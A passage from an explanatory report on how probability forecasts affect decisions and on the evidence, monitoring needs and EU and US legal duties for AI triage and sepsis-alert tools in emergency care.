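Weather forecasters advise people without knowing how much a false alarm or a missed warning would harm them. A 20% chance of frost might justify salting a road but not cancelling a walk, so no single warning level suits everyone. One solution is to give people the probability and let them choose their own threshold for acting.

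LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested this with 284 students from psychology courses, who played the manager of a road-maintenance company. On each of 120 winter nights, they could spend $1,000 of a virtual budget on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was at least 17%. They learned the actual temperature after each decision and could earn a few real dollars by deciding well.

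Everyone saw a forecast temperature, such as 35°F. Some people also saw the chance of frost as a percentage or as a number of days in 100. Others saw a recommendation to salt or not, which correctly applied the 17% threshold without explaining it.

| Added to the temperature | Average loss per night above the minimum | Salted when they should not have | Did not salt when they should have | Trust (1 to 5) |
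|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 30% | 51% | 2.14 |
| Recommendation | $293 | 22% | 51% | 2.21 |
| Percentage | $223 | 10% | 65% | 2.58 |
| Days in 100 | $205 | 21% | 54% | 2.82 |

(The figures are for people who saw the more accurate forecasts first. The two error columns cover only nights with a 10% to 23% chance of frost.)

People who saw a probability lost less money and trusted the forecasts more. The recommendation didn't clearly help, perhaps because people weren't told what it was based on. In a later summary of this research, *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, Joslyn (2021) says that the benefits of a numerical probability do not depend on higher education.

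The result most relevant to triage came when LeClerc doubled the average forecast error. This raised the chance of frost on a night with a forecast of 34°F, because the real temperature could be much further from the forecast. On nights when salting was right at either level of error, people given a probability of frost salted 64% of the time with the smaller error and 72% with the larger one. Among people not given a probability, the rate fell from 63% to 58%. Without the probability, people learned only that the forecasts were unreliable, and not that this called for more caution.

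When the chance of frost was just above the threshold, between 17% and 23%, people who saw a probability salted less often than those who didn't, although salting was the better choice. The few who mentioned a cut-off put it at about 31% on average, nearly twice the correct figure. This cost them little in the game, since leaving the road unsalted at a 20% risk costs $1,200 on average, compared with $1,000 for salt. The error would matter more where a single missed case can be fatal.

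### False alarms and trust

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, suggest that past false alarms may be one important reason people ignore weather warnings. LeClerc cites reports that 40% of residents stayed despite mandatory evacuation orders for Hurricane Ike in 2008, as did about two-thirds in some of the most exposed parts of New York before Hurricane Sandy in 2012. These figures don't isolate the effect of false alarms, because people also stay when they have no car or nowhere to go.

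A well-chosen threshold can still produce many false alarms. If a manager salts the roads on every night with a 20% chance of frost, the salt will be unnecessary on about four nights out of five, even though salting was the right decision each time. Those nights look like mistakes if forecasters announce "frost tonight", but people will expect them if forecasters give the 20% probability.

But giving a probability did not restore trust among people who had first seen less accurate forecasts. In LeClerc's experiment, these people rated the later, better forecasts at 2.36 out of 5, compared with 2.86 from people who had seen the better ones first. Among those who saw the less accurate forecasts first, people given a probability also did no better than the others. A hospital that uses a triage tool before adjusting it to its own patients could lose its nurses' trust in the same way, and correcting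 the tool later might not restore that trust quickly.

### What carries over to the triage desk

Triage tools could easily copy VioGén's forms and review times without a better predictive model. A triage screen could record "not measured" as an answer, show the doctor which items the nurse could not measure, and set the time of the next check based on the patient's triage level.

Allegheny's experience also supports showing nurses the readings behind a score, though nurses may not do as well as the call workers there, who had more time to look through the records.

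Allegheny's override rule is probably a better model for triage than VioGén's. A nurse could raise a patient's level alone but would need a colleague's agreement to go below the tool's recommendation. Unlike a ban on downward changes, this would let staff correct some of the tool's false alarms when the department is full. If no colleague is free, the higher level would stand for the time being.

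The weather experiments suggest that triage tools should show the threshold for escalation next to the patient's risk. Many of LeClerc's participants thought a 20% chance of frost was too small to act on, and a nurse may think the same of a 6% risk. "6%; escalate above 4.8%" would be harder to dismiss, although his experiment didn't test that format. His participants also had fixed costs and saw the result of all 120 decisions. Nurses have neither fixed costs nor such complete feedback, so probabilities may help them less.

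## Results in hospital use and the legal duties on triage tools

Most of the results so far come from past records, written cases or simulations. A tool that did well on old records may do worse in an emergency department, where readings arrive late, colleagues interrupt the nurse and every false alarm takes up staff time. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reviewed studies published up to February 2025 and found 20 with some evidence about real use. Only 8 of the 20 tested a tool live or prospectively, on patients as they came in, and 7 relied entirely on past records.

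### Tools in working departments

Three US emergency departments adopted TriageGO, commercial software that advises nurses on triage levels. In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) examined its financial effects from the perspectives of a hospital manager and a policy maker. They used data from 170,723 visits in the 180 days before adoption and the 180 days after. The two perspectives can differ because faster flow can allow a hospital to see more patients, which brings it income but may only add to an insurer's bill.

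Money and patient flow are only indirect evidence about safety, because a department could move patients through faster and still leave the same emergencies waiting. If the two periods ran back to back, they also covered different seasons, and a department that sees fewer chest infections in summer will probably move patients through faster then, whatever software it uses. Three of the eight researchers work for Danaher Diagnostics, part of the group that sells TriageGO, which is another reason for an independent team to repeat the study.

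Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, avoided the problem of seasonal differences by randomly assigning 18,000 adults to triage with the ESI, the Manchester system or an AI-supported system. With the AI-supported system, the odds of dying in the department were 0.39 times those with the Manchester system (95% interval 0.32 to 0.47), and the complication rate was 4.42% instead of 10.25%.

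These results are hard to believe. If the interval comes from a simple comparison of two groups of 6,000, it implies about 375 deaths in the Manchester group, or 6% of ordinary adult arrivals. Very few emergency departments have a death rate close to that. The AI-supported system would also have had to prevent about three in five deaths, mostly by changing the order in which patients were seen. But many people who die in an emergency department arrive too ill for that order to matter. Boğa is the paper's only author and ran the trial in one busy department. The results deserve little weight until someone else gets similar ones.

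The Becker's Hospital Review article *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes a study that compared how well a model and more than 500 nurses at seven hospitals predicted which patients would need admission, across nearly 50,000 visits. The model was trained on more than a million earlier visits, and adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not significantly improve accuracy.

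This is a little surprising, because nurses can see things that a record leaves out, such as the breathless man's blue lips. But blue lips are probably better evidence of how he will do in the next ten minutes than of whether he will still be in hospital tomorrow.

There is even less evidence from general practice, although patients increasingly make their first contact online. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) reports that monthly online consultations in England rose from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025. It also cites a review of 22 studies of AI-supported triage, none of which used real patient data from routine general practice.

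A separate review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. The 2% figure may come from a stricter definition that counted only potentially harmful errors. Patients also don't always follow a tool's advice. In one study, 53% of those the tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department in the next 48 hours.

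None of these studies reported a serious adverse event that researchers attributed to the tool, but some were too small to rule such events out. In one small study, the tool under-triaged 14 of 126 cases, and none of the 14 involved life-threatening symptoms. With so few cases, the true rate of life-threatening errors could still be a little over 2%.

### Good ranking without a threshold

Ashour and El-Banna pooled four studies in which AI models predicted critical illness or deterioration in adults. The combined c-statistic was 0.874 (95% interval 0.845 to 0.898), so the models ranked patients well. The four studies differed a lot, and the reviewers estimate that the c-statistic in a new study could fall anywhere from 0.80 to 0.92. In the four studies that made a direct comparison, the AI model's c-statistic was 0.065 to 0.120 higher than the alternative's.

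A c-statistic doesn't show what will happen once a hospital chooses a threshold. Suppose 300 of 10,000 arrivals are emergencies, and that the scores of emergencies and of other patients form two bell curves of the same width. A tool with a c-statistic of 0.874 could then work in either of these ways:

| Share of emergencies escalated | Missed emergencies | Needless escalations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | About 3,600 |
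| 70% | 90 | About 1,300 |

With the earlier 20-to-1 weighting, the 70% setting does less harm than the 90% setting, about 3,100 units compared with 4,200, because finding the extra 60 emergencies takes too many beds. But if escalation means only a quick look by a senior nurse who judges every case correctly, counted as 0.3 units of harm, the 90% setting does less harm, about 1,700 units compared with 2,200.

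A hospital therefore needs to know the error rates at the threshold it plans to use. Ashour and El-Banna found that studies often left out these rates, reported calibration poorly and seldom tested their models on patients from elsewhere. They conclude that good ranking does not show that a tool is ready for clinical use.

They also projected the effects of AI-assisted triage on 10,000 visits. Under their assumptions, it would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses and cause 45 to 120 more needless escalations. No hospital has observed these effects. If a missed critical illness counts as 20 units of harm and a needless escalation counts as 1, even the worst combination, 12 more illnesses found and 120 more needless escalations, would be worthwhile. In a crowded department where a needless escalation counts as 3, that combination would cause 360 units of harm to prevent 240.

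### Epic's sepsis alerts

The projected benefit also depends on staff acting on the tool's alerts. Staff tend to respond less after seeing many false or unhelpful alerts, a tendency called alert fatigue. A well-known case involves a sepsis model from Epic, an American company whose software many hospitals use to store patient records.

Hospitals have good reason to want early alerts for sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4% increase in mortality. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used a formula with fixed coefficients, and several independent evaluations found that it performed poorly.

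*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested this version in two county emergency departments. The researchers concluded that it did not reach a meaningful sensitivity. If alerts had been issued at random, the specificity would have been similar, and patients without an alert would have been about as likely to be free of sepsis.

The study also identifies a circularity in such tests. The alert was live throughout, so it may have prompted doctors to order antibiotics and blood cultures, and those orders may have changed the score. If a score rises because a doctor has already ordered antibiotics, the alert can look like a correct prediction even though it comes too late to help.

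In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* discusses two explanations. One is distribution shift, since the model's developers had no records of patients with the new disease. The other is that many alerts were justified, because more than a quarter of patients in hospital during the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Even justified alerts would have burdened staff who had no time to act on them.

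Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. Each hospital trains it on its own patients. It combines many decision trees instead of using one fixed formula, and it predicts sepsis using a newer international definition. It seems to rank patients much better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found c-statistics between 0.82 and 0.92. But results varied widely between institutions, and staff received many alerts, few of which were correct.

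How good the new version looks depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* did both:

| | Each hospital stay counted once | Every prediction counted |
|---|---|---|
| C-statistic | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 14.5% | About 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | About 6 | About 24 |

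The software scores the same patient many times. If a patient without sepsis triggers ten alerts in a week, counting by patient gives one mistake, while counting by alert gives ten. Counting by alert is closer to a nurse's experience. A nurse who takes two minutes to check each alert will spend about 50 minutes for every correct one, and the researchers doubt that staff could keep this up in routine care.

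One remedy, which the study of four health systems recommends, is to silence repeated alerts. But software that stays silent for 12 hours after a nurse dismisses an alert will not alert staff if the patient gets worse in the second hour. A safer rule would end the silence as soon as a new reading crossed a set limit.

Another remedy is to check doubtful alerts against the clinical notes. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that adding a language model to COMPOSER to do this improved clinicians' acceptance of its alerts without delaying antibiotics.

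Evidence that sepsis alerts help patients has also grown. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency-department studies with 19,580 patients, in which the risk of death with sepsis alerts was 0.81 times the risk without them (95% interval 0.71 to 0.91). This result covers sepsis alerts in general, not Epic's model specifically. If many of the studies compared earlier patients with later ones, general improvements in sepsis care could explain part of the lower risk. Kshatri argues that hospitals should judge an alert by whether patients get tests and suitable antibiotics sooner, without too many alerts or more unnecessary treatment.

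### What a service should track

The differences between hospitals are a reason to test a tool locally before anyone relies on it. A hospital can run the software silently for a few months, recording its recommendations without showing them to nurses, and compare them with what happened to the patients. After launch, it should keep tracking at least four things:

| What to track | What it can reveal |
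|---|---|
| Under-triage by age, ethnicity and language | The tool is less safe for some patients |
| Share of cases with no answer | A data feed has failed, or new kinds of patient are arriving |
| Recommendations that staff raise, and those they lower | The tool's levels are too low or too high |
| Waiting times of patients who were not escalated | Caution about some patients is delaying others |

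For the first of these, Alamoudi and colleagues suggest that hospitals set limits in advance. For example, a hospital should review and correct the model if its sensitivity differs by more than 5 percentage points between two groups.

Such a limit is hard to apply to small groups. Suppose a tool finds 85% of emergencies in each of two groups, and each group has 100 emergencies a year. Chance alone would produce a measured gap of more than 5 points in over a quarter of years. If the tool really finds 85% in one group and 80% in the other, the hospital needs about 900 emergencies from each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If 3% of arrivals are emergencies, that means 30,000 visits from each group.

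A small hospital would have to pool its data with other hospitals. In the meantime, it can review the chart of every emergency it missed. The charts may reveal a pattern, such as several patients who needed an interpreter, long before the statistics do.

Errors are also hard to count. If a patient gives up waiting and enters intensive care at another hospital the next day, the first hospital's records may show no mistake. A correct warning can also be counted as a false alarm, because a patient whom nurses escalate and treat in time may never become critically ill. Silent testing avoids this second problem because the tool can't yet affect anyone's care.

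The hospital should also break down abstentions by patient group. A tool could look equally accurate for English speakers and other patients only because it abstains on many more of the other patients' difficult cases. The patients it abstains on then depend entirely on how the hospital handles cases without an answer.

Hospitals need to count upward and downward overrides separately. If nurses change 60 of 1,000 recommendations, the override rate is 6% whether they raised the urgency of 50 patients and lowered it for 10 or the reverse. But the first case suggests that the tool underestimates urgency, and the second that it overestimates it. Outcomes help show whether the nurses were right. If 15 of the 50 patients they moved up had emergencies, the tool fails to account for something nurses can see. A falling override rate could mean that the tool has improved or that nurses have stopped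 checking it.

The last item in the table covers the people who wait longer because of over-triage. Averages can hide a few very long waits, so the hospital should look at the longest ones and at how many people leave before anyone has assessed them. If waits lengthen after launch but staff find no more emergencies than before, the tool's threshold is probably too low. Staffing and demand also affect waits, so the hospital should compare similarly busy shifts from before and after launch.

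Alamoudi and colleagues also recommend version control, audit logs and repeated validation. Recording which software version produced each recommendation would let a hospital tell whether a jump in errors followed an update or a change in its patients.

### The European Union's AI Act

Some of this monitoring will become a legal duty in the European Union. The AI Act lists systems for triaging emergency patients among its high-risk uses. It exempts some listed software that does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not software that profiles people. A tool that predicts an individual patient's health will therefore probably not be exempt.

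The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to uses the Act lists, including emergency triage, and the second to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Triage software that is also a medical device may fall into both groups.

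The Act requires developers to design a high-risk tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. They must also monitor the tool in use and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Knowing about automation bias probably does little to prevent it, though, given how the physicians with AI training in Pakistan responded to flawed advice. It might help more to show nurses the readings behind a recommendation, or to ask them for their own triage level first, but the Act doesn't require either.

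The duty to let people reverse a tool's output could also affect rules on overrides. A hospital that lets nurses raise the tool's level but never lower it might have to explain how they can still oversee the tool properly. Requiring a colleague's agreement to lower a level would be easier to defend, as long as a colleague is usually available.

The Act sets no maximum rate of under-triage and no rule for when a tool must withhold an answer. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the instructions must state that level and any known circumstances that could affect it. A missing oxygen reading is such a circumstance. Before buying a tool, a hospital could reasonably ask the developer for the tool's error rates with and without an oxygen reading.

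### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, the main question is whether a tool counts as a medical device, which would bring it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions:

- It does not process medical images or signals from devices such as heart monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
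- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, keeps software for time-critical decisions outside the exemption. A clinician who has to act within minutes may not have time to check the basis for a recommendation, even if the screen displays it. Most emergency triage tools would therefore presumably count as devices. The same model might be exempt if a clinic used it to arrange next week's appointments, provided it met all four conditions.

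The FDA's revised guidance is less strict about software that gives only one recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies for the exemption. This does little for an emergency triage tool that recommends a single level, because the time pressure still disqualifies it from the exemption. The guidance is not legally binding, so a developer could argue for a different reading.

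The exemption covers only software for health professionals. A chatbot that advises the breathless man at home whether to go to hospital doesn't qualify, even if it explains its reasons clearly. Whether the FDA treats the chatbot as a device depends largely on its intended use, which the agency judges partly by how the company describes and markets the chatbot.
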